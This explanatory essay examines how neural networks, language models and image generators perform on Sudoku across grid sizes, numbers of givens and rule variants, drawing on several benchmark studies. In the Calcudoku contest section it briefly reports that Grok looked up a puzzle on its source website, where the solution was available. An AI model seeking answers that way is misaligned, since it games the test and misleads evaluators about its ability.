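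## How accuracy changes with grid size and number of givens

A model without a solver has to fill in every blank correctly, and larger grids usually have more blanks. Its solve rate should therefore fall as grids grow, even if its accuracy per cell stays the same. The decline is evidence of weaker reasoning only if it is steeper than the extra blanks alone would predict.

### How small errors add up

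Suppose a model fills each blank correctly with probability $p$, and an error in one cell has no effect on any other. It then solves a puzzle with $N$ blanks with probability

$$P(\text{solved}) = p^N.$$

A model that fills each blank correctly with probability $p = 0.99$ would solve 89% of puzzles with 12 blanks, 58% with 55 and 2% with 400. These are plausible numbers of blanks for a sparse 4×4 grid, an ordinary 9×9 grid and a 25×25 grid, so the solve rate can fall sharply as grids get larger even if accuracy per cell stays the same.

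Real errors tend to come in groups, as they did in Park's test, where one wrong digit could lead to errors in every later prediction. If a model writes each digit once per row, any row with a mistake has at least two, because putting a 5 where the 7 belongs makes the 5's own cell wrong too. Most of the errors also occur in the harder puzzles.

For a given cell accuracy, this clustering of errors raises the solve rate. For example, if 100 puzzles have 55 blanks each and a model fills in 55 cells wrong in total, its cell accuracy is 99%. About 42 puzzles would contain errors if the wrong cells were scattered at random, but only five or six would if they came in groups of ten, with each group in a single puzzle.

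The formula also assumes that $p$ is the same at every size, which causes an error in the opposite direction. A blank on a larger grid usually has more candidates, and its digit may depend on a longer chain of deductions, so $p$ tends to fall. Measured accuracy can therefore be well above $p^N$ at each size and still drop faster between sizes than the formula predicts with a constant $p$.

### What symbol equivariance means

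Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer between grid sizes in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (March 2026). They trained three small recurrent networks (HRM, TRM and their own design, SE-RRM) only on 9×9 puzzles, then tested them on other sizes without further training.

A solver $f$ is symbol-equivariant if relabelling the digits before solving has the same effect as relabelling them afterwards. For any relabelling $\pi$ and puzzle $X$,

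$$f(\pi(X)) = \pi(f(X)).$$

If the digits in a standard Sudoku puzzle are relabelled, every correct solver's answer is relabelled in the same way. The designs of HRM and TRM do not guarantee this, because they represent each digit with its own learned vector and can treat a 3 differently from a 7, as HRM did in Ren and Liu's relabelling test.

SE-RRM gives every cell a separate slot for each digit, like a full set of pencil marks. If a cell contains a given 7, its 7-slot receives a learned vector and its other slots receive zeros. All digits share the same vector, so only the slot identifies the digit. Blanks have their own slot and vector. Each layer then works in three steps:

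1. For each digit separately, the network compares that digit's slots across all the cells. This is where it can detect that a row already has a 7.
2. Within each cell, it compares the slots of the different digits. This is where it can detect that only one candidate is left.
3. One small network, the same for every slot, updates the result.

The model fills the cell with the digit whose slot scores highest. Relabelling the puzzle only reorders the slots, so it cannot change the logic of the answer. The design also allows a tenth digit to be added without new parameters, whereas HRM and TRM have no vector for a 10. However, the main part of the computation is multiplied by the number of symbols.

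### Results from 4×4 to 25×25

Freinschlag and colleagues trained their networks on 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, with 1,000 altered copies of each, and ran every network for 16 rounds per puzzle. They also tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, without tools. Each entry gives the solve rate, then the accuracy on blank cells.

| System | 4×4 (288 puzzles) | 9×9 (422,786 puzzles) | 16×16 (216 puzzles) | 25×25 (42 puzzles) |
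|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 0% / 29.19% | 63.53% / 86.11% | cannot run | cannot run |
| TRM | 0% / 45.88% | 71.94% / 89.80% | cannot run | cannot run |
| SE-RRM | 95.46% / 99.15% | 93.73% / 97.58% | 0% / 51.95% | 0% / 31.49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% / 100% | 21.67% / not given | no solutions | no solutions |

The language model's 9×9 score is based on far fewer puzzles than the other scores. Its published error range is consistent with solving 13 out of 60 puzzles. This test uses the TRM version with attention because the higher-scoring version only accepts grids of 81 cells.

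The 9×9 results show how badly the independence assumption fails. The puzzles have about 56 blanks on average, which gives the following predictions.

| Network | Solve rate if errors were independent | Actual solve rate | Average wrong cells in a failed puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 0.02% | 63.53% | about 21 |
| TRM | 0.2% | 71.94% | about 20 |
| SE-RRM | 25% | 93.73% | about 22 |

When these networks fail, they get more than a third of the blanks wrong on average. SE-RRM fails much less often than the other two, but when it does, it gets just as large a share of the blanks wrong.

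SE-RRM solved none of the puzzles on the larger grids. Under the formula, a network would need a cell accuracy of about 99.5% to solve half of the puzzles with 150 blanks. Clustering lowers that requirement, but 51.95% is still far below it. Freinschlag and colleagues point out that the cell accuracies are well above random choice, which would give about 6% at 16×16 and 4% at 25×25. This is a weak comparison, because a program that only avoided the digits already in a cell's row, column and box would also do much better than random choice.

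The 25×25 result is the least certain. Zero solved out of 42 puzzles is consistent with a true solve rate of up to about 8%. The 42 puzzles are the ones that Z3, a conventional solver, solved from a collection of 100, so they are probably easier than the rest.

Sixteen rounds may also be too few for a large grid. On 9×9 puzzles, running SE-RRM for 128 rounds instead of 16 raised its solve rate from 93.73% to 98.84%. The same change raised TRM's solve rate from 71.95% to 79.78% and HRM's from 63.53% to 68.15%. If some 9×9 puzzles need more than 16 rounds, many 16×16 puzzles probably do too.

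### Did HRM and TRM learn the rules?

Freinschlag and colleagues conclude from HRM and TRM's zero accuracy on 4×4 puzzles that the networks never learned the intrinsic rules of Sudoku. This is a natural reading, because a person who can solve 9×9 puzzles finds 4×4 ones trivial. But that person would also be told that the boxes are now 2×2, and the networks were not.

HRM and TRM also number the cells in a single line, row after row, so the cell directly below r1c1 comes nine places later on a 9×9 grid but four places later on a 4×4 grid. A network that had perfectly learned that the first nine cells must all differ could not satisfy that rule on a 4×4 grid, where those cells cover two rows and part of a third and there are only four digits. We should therefore expect a network that had learned the 9×9 rules as facts about particular positions to fail on 4×4 grids.

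SE-RRM records a cell's row and column separately, so the same-row and same-column relations carry over to any size. This difference might explain much of the gap at 4×4, but its effect can't be separated from that of symbol equivariance in this comparison. On standard 9×9 puzzles, SE-RRM did only slightly worse when its designers gave each digit its own starting vector, although a network can learn to treat the digits alike even then. The clearest benefit of shared starting vectors is that the network can accept symbols it didn't see in training.

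It is less clear how SE-RRM handled the smaller boxes. In training, r1c1 and r2c3 always shared a 3×3 box, so they always held different digits. In the solution to the 4×4 puzzle with five givens, both cells are 3. A network that always applied 3×3 boxes would get such grids wrong, so the 95.46% suggests that SE-RRM learned something more flexible.

The scores of zero show that HRM and TRM did not learn the rules in a form that works at every grid size. That is a limitation for systems meant to reason, but it does not show that they failed to learn the rules of 9×9 Sudoku. TRM's cell accuracy of 45.88% suggests that some of what it learned carried over.

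### Language models and rising difficulty

Controlled evidence is scarcer for language models. In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues published tests of six models on nine kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku. The models included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. For Sudoku, they kept the grid at 9×9 and described difficulty by the number of blanks, the average number of candidates per blank, and how deeply a solver program has to backtrack. This is better than counting givens alone, because a puzzle can have many blanks but only one candidate for most of them.

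Across the nine kinds of puzzle, accuracy was high on simple instances and then dropped suddenly, often by more than 50%, beyond a threshold that depended on the puzzle. The researchers call this reasoning collapse. They hypothesize that genuine step-by-step reasoning should get worse gradually, while shortcuts learned from training data should fail abruptly.

The formula at the start of this section gives a reason to doubt that test. Utsho and colleagues use a version of it themselves, with the number of moves in place of the number of blanks. In Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, $n$ disks take at least $2^n - 1$ moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven and 0.6% with nine. This drop looks like a collapse even though the model is equally reliable at every move. Sudoku grids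 also grow quickly, from 16 cells to 81 to 256, so a steep drop in accuracy between sizes doesn't by itself show that the model changed how it reasons.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (June 2026) measured accuracy and the number of tokens on 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty, with five puzzles of each kind per level, or 105 per level. The table gives the share of puzzles solved and the average number of tokens.

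| Model | Trivial | Human easy | Human normal | Human hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8%, 4,154 | 69.5%, 10,180 | 58.1%, 17,274 | 5.7%, 19,862 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1%, 7,695 | 53.3%, 20,633 | 44.8%, 27,038 | 0%, 36,787 |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1%, 10,602 | 56.2%, 29,714 | 41.0%, 43,751 | 1.0%, 61,307 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 69.5%, 10,257 | 44.8%, 19,033 | 21.0%, 23,104 | 0%, 23,609 |

These results are pooled across puzzle types, so they do not show how accuracy on Sudoku alone changes with difficulty. Five puzzles of one kind would be too few to show this anyway, since solving three of five is consistent with a true rate from 23% to 88%. The harder levels also change grid size and clue density together, in ways that differ between puzzles.

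Between the last two levels, GPT-5's solve rate fell from 58.1% to 5.7%, while it wrote only 15% more tokens. Qwen's output barely grew. Berdoz and colleagues take the results as a sign of fundamental limits that more computation alone will not overcome. But they did not give a model different budgets on the same puzzles, so they could not tell whether more reasoning would have helped, as it did for GPT-5.2 in Waugh's test. All four models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better on the hardest level.

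The same study shows that a long answer does not necessarily contain a long deduction. The researchers turned the models' written reasoning on Tents puzzles into graphs linking each claim to the claims that support it. Longer answers tended to have more checking relative to the steps that led to the solution, with a correlation of 0.53.

### Image and video generators

In *MMGR*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) gave Sudokus to five image generators and three video generators, which draw their answers instead of writing them. They made 300 puzzles, 50 for each combination of two grid sizes and three difficulty levels, and set the difficulty by the number of givens. They requested five outputs per puzzle.

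A program scored each picture by reading its digits and comparing them with the solution. By this measure, no model solved any 9×9 puzzles, and the video generators solved no 4×4 puzzles either. Google's Nano-banana did best among the image generators, solving 32.8% of the 4×4 puzzles with the most givens. GPT-image-1.5 solved 22.67% of the easy 4×4 puzzles, 10.67% of the medium ones and 7.33% of the hard ones, so having fewer givens lowered accuracy on average.

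On easy 4×4 puzzles, Nano-banana filled 73.9% of the blanks correctly, and the newer Nano-banana Pro filled 87.3%. Yet Nano-banana Pro solved only 14.0% of the puzzles, less than half as many as Nano-banana. Its errors, though fewer, must have been spread over more grids.

A second marking method, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the pictures, gave very different results. It credited Nano-banana with solving none of the 4×4 puzzles and the video generator Sora-2 with solving 7.14% of the hard 9×9 puzzles. Cai and colleagues attribute the 9×9 successes to inconsistent judging.

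These scores also depend on how well a model draws. A picture of a 9×9 solution needs 81 legible digits in the right places, and many of the generators altered the givens. A model that had the correct solution and drew each digit legibly 99% of the time would produce a perfect picture in about 44% of attempts. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro scored 65.53% and 63.75% when they solved the Sudokus as text. If they solved every 4×4 puzzle, their accuracy at 9×9 would be about 31% and 28%.

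### What changes when a grid grows

A bigger grid changes several things at once. In the table below, the first columns follow from the rules, and the last column counts the pairs of cells that must hold different values.

| Grid | Cells in the answer | Symbols | Cells that restrict each cell | Pairs that must differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 16 | 4 | 7 | 56 |
| 9×9 | 81 | 9 | 20 | 810 |
| 16×16 | 256 | 16 | 39 | 4,992 |
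| 25×25 | 625 | 25 | 64 | 20,000 |

The number of blanks matters because each one is a chance to make a mistake. With the same number of blanks, a larger grid is usually easier because it has more givens. A 4×4 puzzle with 12 blanks has only four givens, while a 9×9 puzzle with 12 blanks has 69 and will usually have many cells with only one candidate.

More symbols can cause errors before a model starts to reason. A 16×16 puzzle needs either letters or two-digit numbers. If a model writes numbers without spaces, "112" could be 1 and 12 or 11 and 2. A tester can check for such errors by asking the model to copy a finished 16×16 grid.

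The length of the deduction is a separate factor from grid size and number of givens. The 4×4 puzzle with five givens took four rounds of elimination, while a large grid with many givens might take only one or two. A tester could isolate this factor by choosing puzzles that have the same size and number of blanks but need different numbers of rounds.

Larger grids also require longer answers, since a complete 16×16 solution has 256 numbers. Asking for only one cell, chosen from the last that a solver can fill, would shorten the answer while keeping most of the reasoning. If the solve rate then rose sharply, the model was probably failing puzzles while writing out the grid.

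Few existing tests separate these factors. Most models scored lower on Sudoku-Bench as grids grew from 4×4 to 6×6 to 9×9, but the puzzles' rules and difficulty also differ between sizes.

### Why fewer givens is not always harder

Removing a given from a puzzle takes information away from the solver, so it should not make that puzzle easier for a person. But a puzzle with fewer givens can be easier than a different puzzle with more. Williams's examples include 17-given Sudokus that require much easier solving techniques than others with 26.

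The two 4×4 grids from the first section show why the position of the givens matters more than their number. The grids agree in six cells. A puzzle with those six digits as its givens would still have two solutions, while the puzzle with five givens has only one, because its fifth given is in a cell where the grids differ.

In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 4×4 Sudoku in stages. The puzzles had 4 to 8 blanks at first, then 8 to 10, and finally 12, which they give as the most that still allows a unique solution. On 1,000 puzzles with 12 blanks, the model solved 40.9% in one attempt and 74.2% within five.

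If every puzzle had been equally hard for the model, it would have solved about 93% of them within five attempts. It solved fewer, which means that it solved some almost every time and others hardly ever, although all of them had four givens on the same size of grid. The limit of 768 tokens per attempt may explain some of the difference, if certain puzzles needed longer answers.

For a trained network, even a nearly finished grid can be difficult, as HRM's failures on puzzles with a single blank showed.

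### What a fair size curve needs

A fair comparison of grid sizes would use puzzles of similar difficulty at each size. A tester could use only puzzles that naked and hidden singles can solve, with a similar share of blanks and a similar number of cells that can be filled at each step. Larger grids would probably still need more rounds of elimination, so the tester should report that number for each size. To study givens separately, the best method would be to start with one completed grid, delete digits in steps, and test the model on each version. This keeps the solution the same, and each version contains less information than the one before.

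Each data point also needs enough puzzles. At a solve rate near 50%, 100 puzzles leave an uncertainty of about ten percentage points either way, and halving that takes about 400. Testing intermediate sizes, such as 10×10 and 12×12 grids with rectangular boxes, would help show where the decline begins when accuracy drops from 94% at 9×9 to zero at 16×16.

The output budget has to grow with the grid. Karasawa and Ichikawa used a fixed limit of 8,192 tokens, which would allow about 680 tokens per blank in a puzzle with 12 blanks, 150 with 55 and 20 with 400. The budget should grow at least in proportion to the number of blanks, because the amount of searching can grow much faster. It is safer to double the budget at each grid size until the solve rate stops rising, and to report how many attempts ran out of tokens.

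## Whether new rules defeat learned solving strategies

Sakana AI built Sudoku-Bench around variants, which change the rules of Sudoku, because a memorized method should fail on them. Models scored very low on these variants in 2025, but they also scored very low on standard 9×9 puzzles, so the variant scores alone cannot show that new rules caused the failures. Better-controlled tests suggest that rule changes do lower accuracy, but by less than making a puzzle larger or emptier, which keeps the rules the same.

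### Four ways for a puzzle to be new

A puzzle can be new to a solver in several ways, and each makes a different kind of memory useless.

| What is new | Example | Memory that stops working | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels | Every 2 becomes a 3 and every 3 a 2 | Stored answers | Any method for standard Sudoku |
| A constraint | Cells a knight's move apart must differ | A method that checks only rows, columns and boxes | Backtracking with one more check |
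| An interaction of known constraints | The arrows and knight's moves in "Ascension" | A stock of deductions learned for each rule separately | Backtracking, and the separate deductions as building blocks |
| A rule the solver must deduce | Cages that share an unknown total | A ready-made translation from clue to condition | Trying each possible reading of the rule |

Backtracking works under all of these changes because an added rule requires only an extra test. A backtracking solver can still fail if a variant makes the search too long for its output budget or has a rule that the solver cannot state precisely.

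Relabelling the digits is the mildest change, and designers of small networks often train for it. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) randomly relabelled digits and rearranged rows and columns during training, so its network was already used to relabelled puzzles when it was tested. HRM was trained the same way, yet relabelling a puzzle often changed whether HRM solved it.

The scrambling test in *SATNet* goes further by moving cells out of their rows and boxes. Scrambling did not affect SATNet's performance, while two convolutional networks made little progress even on the training puzzles. But the training and test puzzles were scrambled in the same way, so the result doesn't show whether a strategy learned on one layout would work on another.

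### Comparing standard and variant puzzles

Sudoku-Bench has 20 standard and 50 variant puzzles at 9×9. In single-shot mode, 12 of the 13 models Seely and colleagues tested solved no puzzles from either set, so their scores don't show which set was harder. With so few puzzles, a model that solved none could still have a true solve rate of up to about 14% on the standard set and 6% on the variants.

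The exception, o3-mini-high, solved two of the 70, and the published table does not show which two. Even if both were standard puzzles, the difference would be weak evidence, because two puzzles picked at random from the 70 would both be standard about 8% of the time. GPT-5's 18 reported solutions would be enough for a real comparison, but the published total doesn't show how many were standard puzzles. If it did equally well on both sets, about five would be.

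The 6×6 puzzles are more informative because some models can solve them. In *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language*, Maiya, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview 100 standard 6×6 puzzles, and it solved 59. In Sudoku-Bench, the newer o3-mini-high solved one of the 15 variants of that size, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, so the variants were probably much harder for models of that period.

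The variants may have been harder for reasons other than their new rules. About 96% of the standard 6×6 puzzles had 9 to 11 givens, and 93.5% needed only easy or medium techniques. Variants often start with few or no givens and require a difficult first deduction. The same models might also have failed to solve a standard puzzle that demanding.

One failure, the false claim that a variant is missing information, does look like a habit learned from standard puzzles. A researcher could test this by giving a model the same variant with some digits filled in.

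Newer models could make the 9×9 comparison worthwhile. Several models from 2026 appear to score nearly perfectly on the easier Sudokus in *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles. If a model solves nearly all standard puzzles at some difficulty, its failures on equally difficult variants would be much better evidence about the effect of new rules.

### Familiar and unfamiliar types of puzzle

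If models succeeded mainly through practice on a type of puzzle, they should do best on the types they have seen most often. Pencil Puzzle Bench allows a rough test of this because its 20 types include Sudoku and many far less famous puzzles. The table shows the highest score any model achieved on six of these types, each with 15 puzzles.

| Type | What the solver does | Best direct score | Best score using both modes |
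|---|---|---|---|
| Norinori | Shades two cells per region so that each touches exactly one other shaded cell | 93.3% | 100% |
| Shikaku | Divides the grid into rectangles of given sizes | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Hitori | Shades cells until no row or column repeats an unshaded number | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Firefly | Draws paths from dots, some with a given number of turns | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Sudoku | Fills the grid with numbers | 20.0% | 33.3% |
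| Sashigane | Divides the grid into L-shapes | 0% | 20.0% |

The direct scores come from The Aggregate Digest and the combined scores from Waugh. Waugh also confirms that no model solved a Sashigane puzzle in direct mode, and his combined scores for Sudoku and Firefly are consistent with the digest's lower scores.

Sudoku ties for 13th place out of 20 in direct mode, so fame alone doesn't make a puzzle easy for a model. The order of the bottom three types is much less certain, because their direct scores amount to five, three and zero solved puzzles, and a different choice of 15 puzzles could easily change it. Norinori's lead over Sudoku, with 14 puzzles solved against three, is far too large for a different choice of puzzles to reverse.

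Norinori may simply be easier than Sudoku. Each cell is either shaded or unshaded, while a cell in a full-sized Sudoku has at least nine possible values. Some of Waugh's Sudokus may also be larger than 9×9, since his rules allow a grid of any width and he chose a third of the puzzles for having the longest solutions.

GPT-5.2's results also suggest that its low direct score had little to do with understanding the rules. It solved three Sudokus in direct mode and apparently five across both modes, so it must have solved at least two of the three it attempted in agentic mode. To measure how much familiarity helps, a tester would need to know how well the same model would do on the same Sudokus if it had never seen the game.

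### Changing one rule at a time

A clean test would change one rule while keeping the size, the givens and the difficulty the same. The 4×4 puzzle with four givens from the first section is an example. It has two solutions, one with a top row that starts with 3 and 2 and another with a top row that starts with 4 and 2. A white Kropki dot between those two cells means their digits are consecutive, so the first must be 3, while a black dot means one digit is double the other, so the first must be 4.

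Both versions need this one extra deduction, and elimination then fills the remaining cells. Their solutions differ in ten cells, so a model that ignored the dot could not get both right. Adding a rule to a puzzle that already has a unique solution would be a poor test, because a model could solve it without reading the rule.

Liang, Wan and colleagues (2025) altered puzzles on a larger scale in *HardcoreLogic*, which contains more than 5,000 puzzles from ten logic games. Average accuracy across 21 models, including GPT-5, fell from about 64% on the original puzzles to about 35% on the altered ones. A 2026 conference presentation of the work breaks down the change for Sudoku, averaged over the open models and apparently in percentage points.

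| Change to the Sudoku | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Larger grids or more blanks | −39.06 |
| Letters instead of digits, or irregular boxes | −23.11 |
| Added rules, such as no repeats on the diagonals | −13.95 |

Enlarging the search hurt performance almost three times as much as adding rules did. The middle row is difficult to interpret because it combines replacing 1 to 9 with A to I, which leaves the logic unchanged, with irregular boxes, which change which cells must differ. Liang and colleagues attribute the trouble in Sudoku to the irregular boxes. A separate score for the letter substitution would show whether the models had learned to depend on the digits themselves.

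Liang and colleagues may be right that models struggle with small rule changes even when these do not make a puzzle harder, but the Sudoku averages don't establish it. For instance, a puzzle with a diagonal rule can have a unique solution with fewer givens, so some of the 13.95 points could come from sparser grids.

In their analysis of failed attempts across the ten games, misunderstanding or misapplying a rule accounted for 18% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 24% of those by Qwen3-235B and 36% of those by Kimi K2. Factual errors were more common for all three, at 38%, 34% and 58%. So the models usually seem to have understood the rules but made mistakes while applying them. But the analysis covers enlarged puzzles as well as those with new rules, and rule errors may be more common in the latter.

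### Training a network on many sets of rules

The most careful experiment on rule changes used a small network instead of a language model. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) uses 6×6 puzzles in which every row and column contains each digit once. Each puzzle also has two to four extra rules from a pool of 49, which includes boxes, diagonals, the anti-knight rule and rules that link two rows or columns. One linking rule makes each digit in row 6 three more than the digit in the same column of row 1, starting again at 1 after 6, so a 2 in row 1 requires a 5 in row 6, and a 4 requires a 1.

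The network follows HRM's recipe but has only about a million parameters. Gangloff and Hůla trained it on 500 combinations of rules, with 2,000 puzzles for each, in three versions. One version received the extra rules as a short list of symbols. Another received two solved grids that followed the same rules and had to work the rules out. The last received only the puzzle. The researchers then tested four levels of novelty:

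- a new puzzle under a combination of rules from training;
- a new combination of rules that had all appeared in training;
- rules that had each appeared in training, but never in the same puzzle;
- a rule that had not appeared in training, such as the link between rows 1 and 6 with a shift of three, when training had linked those rows only with other shifts.

On new combinations, the network solved 99% of puzzles when symbols gave it the rules and 95% when it had to deduce them from solved grids. This is good evidence that a trained network can learn more than one fixed set of rules. It also means that a deduced rule need not be much harder to use than a given one, at least when it belongs to a familiar family.

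The version without rule information solved 61% of new puzzles that used rule combinations from its training. Presumably the givens often reveal enough about the rules, or the network can guess which rules are likely. Sudoku-Bench has no comparable baseline. Giving models the same variants without their special rules would show how many they can solve anyway.

The results were worse when a new rule combined parts that the network had never seen together. For example, a network might be trained only on links between rows, then tested on a link between columns. It would have learned the symbols for links and columns, but not what they mean together. On rules like this, the version with symbols did worse than the version with no rule information, while the version with solved grids still did better than both. Apparently, a description can be worse than none if the network interprets it incorrectly.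 Solved grids may be safer because they use the same digits as the puzzle.

Gangloff and Hůla's evidence suggests that the limit comes from the mix of rules in training, not from the network's size or the symbolic format. This may not carry over to a language model, which was trained on text that uses the word "column" in many contexts and could interpret "linked columns" without special training. Their rule combinations also differ from those in a puzzle like "Ascension". They drew rules from a pool and kept the combinations that produced usable puzzles, whereas human setters often choose an interaction because it requires an unusual deduction.

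*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) described earlier work on altered puzzles as minimal, but researchers have the tools to do more. *BeyondBench* (2025), for example, includes diagonal, irregular and killer Sudokus, so a tester could build sets of standard and variant puzzles matched in size and difficulty.

### From Sudoku to related puzzles

Another way to test a learned strategy is to train a system on standard Sudoku and give it a different puzzle. In *ClassicLogic*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) trained three systems on Sudokus with handwritten digits, then tested them on three related puzzles without further training. The systems, which include SATNet, combine neural networks with explicit logic. The table shows the percentage of moves that broke a rule.

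| System | Sudoku | Futoshiki | KenKen | Kakuro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATNet | 6.8% | 9.5% | 17.8% | 25.0% |
| Neural Module Network | 15.7% | 17.1% | 31.8% | 45.5% |
| Logical Neural Network | 5.8% | 5.5% | 6.8% | 10.0% |

Shahid and Rothe call this a critical failure to generalize in their text, but write in a table caption that the models generalize well. The results mostly seem to reflect how many of Sudoku's rules each puzzle keeps. Futoshiki has the same row and column rules, plus "greater than" signs between some neighbouring cells, and its error rates are close to those for Sudoku. KenKen also keeps the row and column rules but adds cages with arithmetic clues. Kakuro drops those rules and requires blocks of different digits with given sums, and all three systems made more illegal moves on it than on any other puzzle.

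Training only on Sudoku does not teach a system that the digits in a cage must add up to a given total. Testing HRM or SATNet on killer Sudoku would run into the same problem, since their input has no place for the cages. Gangloff and Hůla's design is better suited to testing new rules because it gives the network a way to determine them.

ClassicLogic also has a hierarchy of solving techniques, which is more useful for studying strategy. The lowest level is constraint propagation, the basic elimination of candidates. More advanced techniques find a pattern and then remove candidates in a similar way.

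- Naked pair: two cells in a row have only the candidates 2 and 8, so no other cell in that row can be 2 or 8.
- X-wing: in each of two rows, a digit fits only in the same two columns, so it cannot appear in those columns in any other row.
- Swordfish: the X-wing argument extended to three rows and three columns.

The generator controls a puzzle's difficulty by deleting clues only while a solver limited to certain techniques can still finish it. Shahid and Rothe trained the systems on easy and moderate puzzles, then tested them on hard ones that need new combinations of the techniques. In all four games, every system succeeded less than 25% of the time.

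They interpret this as an inability to combine known techniques into new ones, but the hard puzzles also take more steps to solve. Their solver applied an average of 12.8 techniques to a moderate Sudoku and 24.7 to a hard one. A system that got each step right 95% of the time would solve about 52% of the moderate puzzles and 28% of the hard ones, even if it had no trouble combining techniques.

Their check of the difficulty levels is also flawed. They report a rank correlation of 0.98 between difficulty and a conventional solver's time, using 33 puzzles at each of three levels, but with groups of that size the correlation cannot exceed about 0.94 unless many of the times are identical.

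### The Calcudoku contest

In *Mainstream AI Agents in a Logic Number Puzzle Contest*, Min (2026) gave ten free chatbots, some in several modes, up to seven Calcudoku (KenKen) puzzles of increasing difficulty. A chatbot dropped out at its first mistake. Two puzzles changed a rule. The fifth used the digits 0 to 7 instead of 1 to 8, and the sixth added the modulo operator, which gives the remainder after a division.

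These changes can stop familiar arithmetic tricks from working. In an ordinary puzzle, a solver can factorize a cage's product to find its digits. If 0 is allowed, a solver who sees a product of 0 learns only that the cage contains a 0.

Six entries reached the fifth puzzle, and four of them failed it. The puzzle used new digits, but it was also the first 8×8 puzzle that Min's site rated difficult, so either could explain the failures. The best entry, Google's Gemini in its "Thinking" mode, solved both altered puzzles and then failed a difficult 9×9 puzzle with ordinary rules. For Gemini, at least, size or difficulty was a greater obstacle than either rule change.

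The contest shows little about how the chatbots solved the puzzles, because the more advanced modes could write and run code. Min did see DeepSeek try many approaches and backtrack when they failed. xAI's Grok searched for the sixth puzzle on the website that Min had taken it from, where it could have downloaded the solution.

### Asking a model to explain its solution

Before looking for strategies in the models' explanations, Maiya and colleagues tested four open models on 2,293 standard 6×6 puzzles, and none solved more than one. The best, Gemma 2 9B, got 50% of the cells right but completed only about 7% of the rows. Llama 3.1 8B got 39.65% of the cells right. If this score includes the givens, a program that copied ten givens and filled the other 26 cells at random would do equally well, so there may have been no strategy to explain.

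The researchers therefore studied o1-preview's explanations for 20 puzzles, 13 of which it had solved. Two raters judged each explanation, giving 40 ratings per question.

| Question | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it justify the solution? | 5% | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| Is it clear and detailed? | 7.5% | 32.5% | 60% |
| Does it teach how to solve Sudoku? | 2.5% | 52.5% | 45% |

The 5% "yes" rate on the first question is two of 40 ratings. Up to 14 of the 40 had little chance of being "yes", because no explanation can justify a wrong grid, but two out of the remaining 26 is still very low. The raters complained that o1-preview gave correct digits without saying why they were correct, and that it misused basic Sudoku terms.

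This is fair evidence that o1-preview explained its solutions badly, and weaker evidence about how it found them. The model reasoned in a long text that OpenAI did not show to users, then wrote a shorter explanation with its answer. It may have searched by trial and error, or made sound deductions and left them out of the explanation. The model dates from 2024, so later ones may explain their solutions much better.

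A polished explanation also would not prove that the model solved the puzzle by deduction, because a model that has guessed the grid can look afterwards for a technique that fits each digit. A tester could check for this by asking for the next forced digit and the reason for it before the model has solved the rest, then using a program to confirm that the reason is valid.

### Solving a puzzle without its break-in

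A model that solves a variant by searching has not solved it the way the setter intended. Whether that should count as reasoning depends partly on how the word is defined, but the answer affects what a high score on Sudoku-Bench would mean.

Seely and colleagues want models to reason more like people. They argue that people prefer precise logic because it saves time and energy, while models resort to brute force. Search also produces little that a solver can use again. Understanding the rising chain of circles in "Ascension" lets a solver look for similar chains in other puzzles, but finding the grid by rejecting thousands of guesses teaches them only that grid.

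On the other hand, a rejected guess is a proof by contradiction, as valid as any elimination technique. Under a new rule, a solver that guesses must also understand the rule well enough to recognise when a guess breaks it. It takes further judgement to choose which cell to try first, or to use sums to limit the cases as Gemini did in "Sumthings".

Search seems to count as reasoning at least partly, because a model that reads an unfamiliar rule, correctly tests guesses against it and reaches the only solution has reasoned about that rule. But models can learn backtracking from the many existing descriptions of it. Success through search would show that a learned strategy still works under the new rule, which is nearly the opposite of what Sakana AI designed the variants to test.

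Models may rely more on search as they improve. Liang and colleagues count brute force as an error and find it more often in the failures of stronger models. It made up 28% of the errors by gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B but 4% of those by Kimi K2. These figures cover only failed attempts, so they do not show how often brute force succeeded.

A tester could distinguish a model that finds the break-in from one that searches by asking for a conclusion that is easy to reach with the break-in and hard to reach without it. For example, the tester could remove every clue from "Ascension" except the arrows that form the chain. The grid would probably have many solutions, but the purple, green, blue and red circles would still have to be 6, 7, 8 and 9. A model that found the chain could give those digits and the reason in a few lines. A model that searched could find a valid grid and read the digits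 from it, but it would have to rule out every alternative to show that they were forced.
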